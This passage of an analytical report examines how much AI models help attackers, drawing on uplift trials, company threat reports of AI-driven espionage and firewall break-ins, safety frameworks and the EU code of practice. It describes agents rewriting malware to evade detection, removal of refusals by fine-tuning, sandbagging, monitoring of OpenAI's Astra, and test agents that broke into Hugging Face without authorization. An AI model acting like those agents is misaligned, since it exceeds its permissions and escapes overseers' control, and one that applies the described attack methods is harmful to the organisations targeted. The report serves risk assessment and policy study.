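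On this written task, an agent did about as well as a typical biologist working with the model. Similarly, in the trial of mid-2025 models, models alone often beat the novices who used them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also cites results in which agents outperformed the median expert on computer-based tasks in DNA design and laboratory automation. For such work, the user's knowledge of biology seems to be becoming less important, and a model-only score may come closer to what an unskilled user could obtain.

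This may not hold for novices in general, because Anthropic's engineers built the scaffold, no novice took part, and there were only five runs. Each of the agent's protocols also contained three to five failures that would have ruined the procedure. An untrained person would have had to find them, probably by watching an experiment fail without knowing why.

Anthropic's experience with later models suggests that users' skill still matters. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes considerable expertise in both the science and language models, and that performance drops quickly when a user steers the model badly. That judgement came from working with the models, not from a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how fast the need for expertise is falling. In the September tests, scientists who were not weapons specialists tried to design a dangerous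 agent with Mythos 5.1, and reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible. The scientists said they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers.

The model gave optimistic plans and presented guesses as figures, but readily revised them when someone objected. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Nobody challenges an agent running alone, which may be one reason the best biologist in the protocol trial finished with fewer critical failures than any of the five agent runs.

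## Records of real attackers: what skill they bring

The uplift trials studied volunteers doing harmless tasks. The main public evidence about people who used AI to spy, steal or extort comes from threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they have found. Anthropic and OpenAI report on accounts that misused their own models. Google does the same for Gemini, and its security company Mandiant investigates break-ins for victims, so Google can also learn about attacks that used other companies' models.

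### Two Google reports, ten weeks apart

Google Threat Intelligence Group's newest report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a program that uses language models to find flaws in popular web applications, then write and carry out attacks on them, without a person approving any step. A Google analyst told Information Age that this was the first example the group had identified of someone automating the whole sequence to break into organisations (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*).

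In September, Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The change in those ten weeks may be smaller than it looks, because Google found the program on a server its operators had left exposed, and the program may have been running for some time. The November report also covers an August campaign in which attackers used language models to draw up target lists and attack hundreds of organisations. Google's September statement was therefore like a failed capability test, in that investigators had looked for something and not found it.

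The September report already included an unusually fast attack, a break-in from the second quarter of 2026 that Mandiant investigated. The attacker, probably motivated by money, gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of written instructions, and in less than six hours planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* notes that larger groups with more resources usually work at this scale. To measure uplift, an investigator would need to know how long the same person would have taken without the chatbot.

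### Four attackers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, mainly Ukrainian and European government bodies and companies connected with military drones. Anthropic considers the evidence consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a group that public reporting links to the Russian state. If that is right, these attackers could already build their own malicious software and run long campaigns. Claude made them faster. When a security product detected one of their tools, AI agents rewrote the tool until the product no longer recognised it, and people stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Anthropic could see much of this work directly, and Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods in July, so the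 account of what the group did is more certain than its identity.

Anthropic had reported another espionage campaign in November 2025 and attributed it to a group backed by China. MSSP Alert's *Google*, a trade press article, gives the main figures. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each attempt.

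*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, explains how the group did this. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to freely available security-testing tools, then let the agent run commands and choose its next steps. The group's individual techniques were ordinary, and dozens of less dangerous attackers used about as many. Guru and colleagues think this scaffold is what made the group more dangerous.

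A state-backed group could presumably have hired people to do the same work, so the model may have saved labour without making any single break-in more likely to succeed. If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could handle five to ten times as many targets. Some security researchers thought Anthropic had overstated the agents' share of the work, and complained that it had not published the technical traces that would help others recognise the attack. Outsiders can't check the percentage without the records of what the agents did.

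The third attacker was a French-speaking activist who worked alone in spring 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, made up of European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. With Claude's help, the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in common website software and built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen personal records. Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning a low-level activist into something like a state-backed group. The evidence for how skilled the activist was beforehand is weaker than the evidence for the break-ins. Someone who builds tools and manages several agents may already have been a good programmer, and it isn't possible to tell from the finished software how much of the skill came from the model.

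Amazon's investigators reported a clearer case of low skill. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) in over 55 countries. The campaign lasted from 11 January to 18 February 2026. The attacker needed no new flaw, because the owners had left the devices' controls open to the internet behind weak passwords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls*, Amazon judged the attacker's technical ability to be limited. Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026) adds that the attacker showed little ability to get into well-defended systems. AI therefore seems to have helped this person attack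 many more easy targets without making much harder ones accessible.

An earlier case suggests that a model can also supply skill an attacker lacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reports that a criminal with only basic coding skills was selling AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If Anthropic judged the seller's skill correctly, the seller probably could not have written the ransomware alone.

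### Skill and risk across 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues also analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. Technical skill is one component of the score, so they removed it before checking whether skilled attackers scored higher on the rest. The correlation was only 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the other components.

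Guru and colleagues conclude that the people who get the most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled. This is evidence against using an attacker's skill as a simple guide to uplift, but the score measures how concerning a case is, not whether the attack worked. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify. An incompetent attacker whose requests led nowhere might not have left enough detail, so skill could matter more among everyone who tried than in these 832 accounts.

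Guru and colleagues found that 80% of these attackers had used Claude Code, which is a good scaffold, so a tester who assumes the typical attacker types questions into a chat window would underestimate them. Most used the model mainly for preparation. About 560 of the 832 sought help writing malicious software, while only 54 used the model to move through a network after breaking in. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

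The share of attackers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, but they also saw more people of low and medium skill using models during live attacks.

One of Anthropic's September cases involved attackers with some training, who were more skilled than novices but less skilled than experienced state hackers. They spoke Chinese. Two were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and one of the group had completed an internship at a security company. They targeted about 50 organisations and also used Claude to search for unknown flaws in network equipment. One automated search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and the attackers knew enough to test Claude's findings on their own copies of the products.

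### What detected cases can show

If investigators have the facts right, a documented attack, like a passed test, shows that at least one person with a given level of skill achieved at least that much. The lack of a documented case doesn't show that nobody has carried out such an attack. These records therefore give a minimum for the number of attackers and for what the best of them can do.

These records don't give a minimum for the typical attacker. Anthropic writes that its September cases are not typical misuse and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Ordinary failures rarely appear in threat reports, so ten published successes could come from 20 attackers, a success rate of 50%, or from 2,000, a rate of 0.5%.

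The cases also lack a control group. The French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. If those were all the attempts and all the successes, the chance of success with the model was about 33%. The chance without it is unknown. A skilled activist might have got into most of the same targets without it, only more slowly, so the uplift in the chance of success would be close to zero. For a complete beginner, that uplift could be nearly the full 33 percentage points. Anthropic tries to estimate uplift from changes in an attacker's speed, scale and depth of access, which is useful for harms that the success rate doesn't measure. But investigators still have to judge what the attacker would have done without AI.

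A single developer may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages. That makes it hard for a developer to measure how much its own model contributed. A banned user may also move to another service.

Anthropic's own interests could also skew what it reports. It has reasons to present its models as powerful and its investigators as effective, but also reasons to play down harm caused with its products. Mandiant's investigations and Microsoft's report can provide a check that more examples from Anthropic would not, because they draw on evidence from victims.

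Developers may disagree partly because they see different attackers at different times. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers were adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that AI had carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in its September report. Attackers may have changed how they use AI, but Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so the two findings don't measure a trend.

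A clear record of misuse may not show how much harm resulted. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites. Few real readers seem to have engaged with them. This fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument that a model may improve a step that was not holding attackers back. But Anthropic stopped the operation early and can see only some of what happens to content after it is published.

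Attacks can be counted without knowing which model the attackers used, but the counts don't show why the number changed. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, Google's count of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, then jumped to 22 in August. AI may have contributed, but better detection could also raise the count, and one unusual month is weak evidence of a trend.

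### How expert methods reach ordinary attackers

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the way of working from the November 2025 campaign in every class of attacker it investigated. The scaffold behind that campaign would once have been a reasonable example of something only a well-resourced group could build, but publicly available programs now provide much of it to anyone who downloads them. The French-speaking activist used one of these programs in spring 2026, about half a year after Anthropic described the campaign. Nobody has shown that the activist or the programs' developers copied the campaign, so this interval doesn't measure how fast the method spread. But a tester who assumed that only states had such tools could have been wrong within about half a year.

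Google has seen the same thing from the victims' side. At the end of October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised defenders on attacks that use these public programs. By November, attackers were using or testing at least four of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. The programs still have a drawback for careful attackers, as they favour speed over stealth and leave recognisable traces, which makes them easier to detect, according to NTN24.

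Sources differ on how much of the gap between states and ordinary criminals remains. Anthropic writes that the main difference is now intent, not sophistication. Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted by Information Age, thinks governments keep an edge in long, targeted operations even as AI makes crime easier for others. The cases fit Costello's view better. The firewall attacker reached hundreds of weak devices but struggled with strong defences, while the suspected Russian group kept adapting its own tools to avoid detection. Someone who downloads a scaffold can copy a method but doesn't gain a state's intelligence, patience or choice of targets.

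Attackers' own funds also limit them less than one might expect, because some steal access to the best models and computing. Google considers the cost of these one of the main barriers for attackers. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a model and bill the key's owner. NTN24 reports that some victims of such theft have been charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and that the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped them.

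At AISI's average of $10 per long cyber attempt, $100,000 would pay for about 10,000 attempts. Thieves may use stolen access for other things or sell it, and the owner can cancel a key after noticing the theft. Still, a tester who bases a poor attacker's token budget on income could set it far too low. Criminals can also get less than they paid for. One group that Anthropic investigated sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

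Restrictions on access seem to have worked better for the most capable models. One financially motivated attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. The same attacker used similar methods against about 30 AI companies in four days. In its September cases, Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. That case was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers. This supports testing a restricted model against the attackers who can reach it, though Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected.

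Those restrictions help only until an open-weight model can do the same work. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If that lag holds, open-weight models that match January's best closed models would be available to download between May and August. The estimate covers two models and one kind of task, so it may not apply to the next release or to biology.

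For an attacker, the delay could be shorter than the difference in test scores suggests, because anyone with the skill can train away an open-weight model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The delay could also be longer for someone without powerful hardware, though ITPro describes a group linked to China that got around this by running a model on cloud systems it had broken into. When attackers run a model themselves, its developer has no record of their requests, so developers' threat reports may miss a growing share of misuse as open-weight models improve.

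### Agents that no attacker directed

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents that developers were testing reached real systems without authorization. In one of them, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and no outside attacker had elicited the break-in. An evaluator who correctly estimated the skill, budget and methods of every criminal and state in the threat reports could still have failed to predict it, because an estimate of U(a) starts with a person who wants to cause harm.

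A capability score would have been more relevant, since an agent that cannot break into a network will not do so during a test. But that score doesn't measure how likely the agent is to go beyond its instructions. The distinction between misuse and autonomous behaviour also affects safeguards. Developers can limit misuse by checking customers' identities, refusing their requests and closing their accounts, but none of that contains an agent that developers have started themselves. Testers need to isolate the agent from outside networks, limit its permissions and be able to stop it.

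The incidents also provide evidence about misuse, though less directly. A developer's test can give agents tools and computing power that many criminals lack, so a break-in during a test doesn't show that a novice could get the same result with a simple request. But some attackers now download scaffolds and steal computing power, so it is less safe to assume that only a developer could provide those conditions.

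## Company frameworks, the EU code and the decisions taken under them

Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but laws now refer to them. In the European Union, developers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, and those who sign it must adopt a framework. California requires large developers to publish one and, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. A framework's wording on how hard testers should try to elicit a capability can therefore have legal consequences.

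### Both readings in OpenAI's framework

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) contains both readings in consecutive paragraphs. In the first, OpenAI aims to measure everything the attacker in its threat model could get out of a model. Testers use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI wants this to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". How they test also depends on the access attackers will have. For example, testers should fine-tune a model if OpenAI plans to publish its weights, because attackers will be able to do the same. Wallace and colleagues' fine-tuning of gpt-oss is an example.

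OpenAI calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and other methods keep improving. It promises to account for this uncertainty, watch for new methods and repeat evaluations as needed, but does not specify the size of the safety margin or a timetable.

The two paragraphs are compatible if the first describes the day of the test and the second describes later attackers, who may have methods the testers never tried.

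AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a developer needs more than a lower bound, since "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". This is a fair criticism of how OpenAI handles low scores. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and for each test OpenAI chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. If the model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or outside testing, but doesn't have to, so it can reach that conclusion from low automated scores alone, even though OpenAI calls such scores lower bounds. How much this matters depends on how far below the real threshold OpenAI sets its warning scores, and the framework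 gives no figures.

OpenAI is more explicit about sandbagging. If a model underperforms on purpose, testers must find a method that overcomes this or use a conservative upper bound on what it would otherwise have scored.

This version was still in use more than a year later. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document about its legal duties in Europe and California, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August it announced changes, which Constantin (2026) described as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI wrote that the framework would "evolve" to bring together safeguards in training and deployment. On 1 September, when OpenAI announced its first Critical rating, it still linked to the April 2025 update. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, has the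 broader scope promised in August. It covers a model's path from research through internal use to release, and safeguards such as isolation and monitoring.

### Thresholds for people and thresholds for models

The thresholds also differ in whether they describe a person or a model. The table summarises OpenAI's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, along with the weapons threshold in Anthropic's 2024 policy, as given in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*.

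| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without a person |
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Not specified | Removing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish |
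| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Nobody, or someone who gives only a broad goal | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack |
| Anthropic (2024), chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining such a weapon and deploying it |

OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology in terms of uplift, so a model's score can show that the threshold has been crossed only when combined with an argument about the people who would use the model. The cyber thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, so testers can compare them with a score more directly.

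OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of AI models. In an invented example, a person has a 2% chance of success with 2021 tools, 10% with an open-weight model that anyone can now download, and 12% with OpenAI's new model. The new model adds two percentage points to the chance the person would have with the open-weight model, but OpenAI's framework counts the full ten-point increase over 2021 tools. Other companies' releases therefore can't move a model back below OpenAI's threshold.

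OpenAI may, however, relax its own safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that if several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards could fall across the industry.

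### Anthropic's policy before and after its rewrite

Anthropic's phrase "realistic attackers" comes from version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from October 2024 to February 2026. To show that a model was below a threshold, Anthropic's testers needed enough resources to extrapolate from their failed attempts to what realistic attackers could achieve. They had to consider scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and to test models without safety training. A model could keep the company's ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic thus chose the attacker according to the realistic-uplift reading and added a safety margin, as the lower-bound reading recommends.

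Version 1 set the margin at a sixfold buffer in scale. When it adopted version 2, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. It could not confidently predict capabilities that far ahead with its techniques, so it had used observations and rough predictions. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step.

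Anthropic nevertheless considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the new policy, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team corrected this, writing that there had been significant under-elicitation but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to change the result. This is a better argument because it separates the size of the error from its effect on the decision. Underestimating a model by 15 tasks is harmless if the threshold is 50 tasks away but serious if it is ten away. A method good enough for 2024's models could therefore be inadequate for later, more capable ones, even if the size of the error stayed the same.

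Anthropic also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. The longer interval should improve elicitation in each round, but it also gives outsiders more time to find new methods before the next round.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite, so the earlier wording about realistic attackers may no longer describe the company's rules. The new policy introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic estimates the risk from all its deployed models. Such an estimate has to account for the people who use a model and the safeguards that limit them, so it is closer to the realistic-uplift reading than a test score alone. Anthropic had revised version 3 three times by the end of May 2026, and the third revision changed the threshold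 for novel weapons.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind builds its margin into the timing of its tests. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, testers use early-warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold that a model crosses when it might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. For example, if the dangerous level were 65 tasks and DeepMind expected scores to rise by up to 15 before it tested again, the alert threshold would have to be 50. This works as long as progress between tests stays within the forecast. DeepMind also tries to give models scaffolds like those people are likely to build around them.

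### A minimum set by attackers

Appendix 3.2 of the EU code's safety and security chapter combines the two readings in one rule. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. They must "at least" match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios, and also match how people are expected to use the model, including the scaffolds and tools. The code's examples of elicitation methods include larger computing budgets, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

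The words "at least" make the attacker's ability a minimum. A tester who matches a group of novices without using a well-known scaffold has met that minimum, but probably hasn't used state-of-the-art methods to minimise under-elicitation. The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A signatory therefore can't justify weak elicitation by choosing a weak attacker.

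Other parts of the code limit this obligation. Its introductory principles call for effort proportionate to the risk, and allow less advanced methods when they can conclusively rule a risk out. The glossary defines elicitation as revealing the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained", which is narrower than all the capabilities that any method could reveal.

The code gives no skill level or budget for the attackers whom testers must match. Signatories write the risk scenarios for elicitation themselves, so two companies could follow the same rule and test against very different attackers. The code does specify skill and budget for protecting models from theft, where one of the threats is a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. That is close in scale to the million-dollar attacker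 in the forecast that Hobbhahn apparently proposed.

The code also requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for under-elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that users might get around, but the code doesn't specify its size. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can show whether a model failed because it lacked an ability or because a tool was broken, though five may easily miss an occasional fault.

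The code's exemption for similar models has weaker elicitation requirements. A signatory may treat a new model as no more dangerous than one it has already judged safe if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gain more from a large token budget. Two models could therefore score equally on a quick test but differ considerably when an attacker lets them run for longer. The code partly addresses this by requiring a wide safety margin and allowing the exemption only when there is no other reason to expect a material increase in risk.

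Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

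### What developers reported and promised

The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* compares the code's Appendix 3.2 with the elicitation that eight companies reported for models from 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token budgets, automatic summaries during long cyber tasks, tools, a version without refusals, and prompts revised after it studied failures. OpenAI reported up to twelve attempts at each cyber challenge for GPT-5. It also reported special training, scaffolds and prompts, but did not specify which evaluations used them. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between ten and fifty attempts in cyber tests. On machine-learning research tasks, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours, with each set totalling about 32 hours.

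The number of attempts can make a large difference. If a model solves a task on 5% of independent attempts, twelve attempts give about a 46% chance of at least one success, and fifty give about 92%. But a list of methods doesn't show that testers matched their attackers unless there is also an account of what the attackers could do. The institute found no mention of relevant elicitation for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Those companies may have done such work without reporting it, but outsiders can't give much weight to a low score without knowing how testers obtained it.

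The December 2025 assessment *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored companies' promises rather than their test reports. It rated twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. One criterion was whether a company justifies its elicitation by comparing it with the likely efforts of threat actors. One company received 75% on this criterion, which was high for this assessment, since a framework that combined the best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54% overall.

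The raters acknowledge that the scores involve judgement, and that companies may do more or less than they promise. They scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could therefore score well on the elicitation criterion by promising to match attackers, even if the attackers it chose were too weak. The assessment also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so it doesn't describe the framework Anthropic used for its most recent decisions.

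### Claude Opus 4: unable to rule out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, on 22 May 2025. Its policy required these stricter safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this capability in earlier models. It applied the safeguards to Opus 4 because it could no longer do so, although it had not established that the model had the capability. The evidence included the trial in which participants with Opus 4 wrote much better plans than those with only the internet.

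Anthropic treated the results here both as an estimate of realistic uplift and as a lower bound on capability. It measured uplift in people and defined its threshold in terms of a particular kind of attacker. But it treated doubt as a reason for stronger safeguards, because an incomplete plan in a two-day trial did not show the most that an attacker could achieve. Its policy also supported this caution, since a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if it was far enough from the threshold.

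According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company developed classifiers to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. These programs check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic had published an outline of its plans in October 2024, seven months before it needed them, so it did not have to start its precautions from nothing. ASL-3 also includes stronger protection against theft of the weights. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves this protection must stop, removing sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. A developer's choice of which attackers to defend against therefore affects how strong the safeguards must be, as well as when a model needs them.

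Anthropic handled uncertainty differently in February 2026, when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It judged that the model had not, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to analyse the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised when it released an earlier model. It could therefore take much of the required precaution without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

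### Precautionary ratings at OpenAI

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although the company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's framework, the biological evaluations cover both the information needed to make a weapon and a model's ability to use relevant tools. A score on such tests doesn't show what a novice would achieve with the model's help, so OpenAI applied safeguards as a precaution.

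A month later, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss, even after adversarial retraining, did not reach High capability in biology. The two decisions are consistent, because they concerned different models and OpenAI had stronger evidence about gpt-oss. But they show that how a model is released affects whether its score is read as a lower bound or as an estimate of realistic uplift. OpenAI could keep monitoring ChatGPT agent and add safeguards later, but it could not recall gpt-oss, so it tried to establish the worst case before release.

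GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. OpenAI's cyber evaluations of GPT-5 had used capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks. Success on such tasks doesn't prove that a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected real targets, one of the capabilities that would qualify it as High. OpenAI had high scores on imperfect tests and applied the classification without waiting for better evidence.

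The framework allows this. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI can begin preparing safeguards before it makes a formal decision. But outsiders can learn little about the model itself from a precautionary rating. "High" could mean that OpenAI thinks the model has probably crossed the threshold, or only that it can't rule out a small chance that it has. The difference matters a lot to someone estimating the risk from a stolen copy.

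### GPT-6 Astra: from possible to Critical

The next step up in cybersecurity took less than seven months. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before from expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI compared its approach to its 2025 approach to biology. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High, according to Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026).

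OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the immediate effects of the preliminary finding. OpenAI isolated work involving Astra more strictly and automatically monitored the model whenever it used tools inside the company. If the monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. On 18 August, many Astra training runs and evaluations were still on hold because they did not meet the new requirements.

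OpenAI had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run. Those decisions were partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, so they don't show how much a "cannot rule out" finding by itself disrupts training.

After further evaluations, OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, given "the right tools and access". OpenAI described a well-elicited model and did not mention how skilled its user had to be, which fits the lower-bound reading and the wording of the threshold. However, the two readings largely agree for a model that needs so little guidance.

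Two days after the announcement, OpenAI began releasing Astra with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company restricted the strongest cyber functions. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The capability finding determined how much protection Astra needed, while OpenAI designed the protections around the people who might use it.

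The decision also tested OpenAI's written rules. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, but in August 2026 it was still planning the revision, and the September announcement linked to the old version. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI specified new requirements in August and let work on Astra continue where it met them. But OpenAI decides when a model becomes Critical, what the standard is and whether the safeguards meet it, so outsiders would find it hard to show that the company had broken this rule. The raters in the December 2025 assessment had criticised this kind of discretion across the industry.

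### Mythos 5: substantial help below the threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 nevertheless states that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

Anthropic had revised that threshold on 26 May, two weeks earlier. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in an independent record of company policies, the earlier wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the revision a clarification and said it would "better track the threat model of concern".

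With the new definition, the two findings are consistent. A model could save a well-funded team months of work without replacing the few specialists whose knowledge the team lacks. If the lack of those specialists is the main obstacle, the threshold is a sensible application of the realistic-uplift reading, because it depends on whether the model removes that obstacle. But the same model could help a team that already has the specialists finish sooner or try more designs, and a threshold based only on replacing experts would not count that gain.

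The conclusion might have been harder to defend under the earlier wording, since a model that significantly helps well-resourced actors may also help teams with somewhat less money. Mythos 5 would not necessarily have crossed the old threshold, though, because that threshold concerned a different group. Anthropic's decision is harder to compare with its earlier ones because the definition changed along with the model.

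Well-resourced attackers are the most likely to have, or be able to hire, the skill that Anthropic considers necessary for getting the best scientific work out of a model. Results from a short exercise, such as the crop-protection task that Anthropic set for teams using Mythos 5, could greatly understate how much the model would help these attackers over a year of work. For them, the gap between "significantly help" and CB-2 could therefore be smaller than the test results suggest.

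## Which findings should trigger action under each reading

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) criticize company frameworks for setting thresholds for action without estimating how much harm to expect on either side of them. They argue that a developer who measures only capability can't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether the reduction is enough. They tried instead to convert test scores into money lost to cyberattacks.

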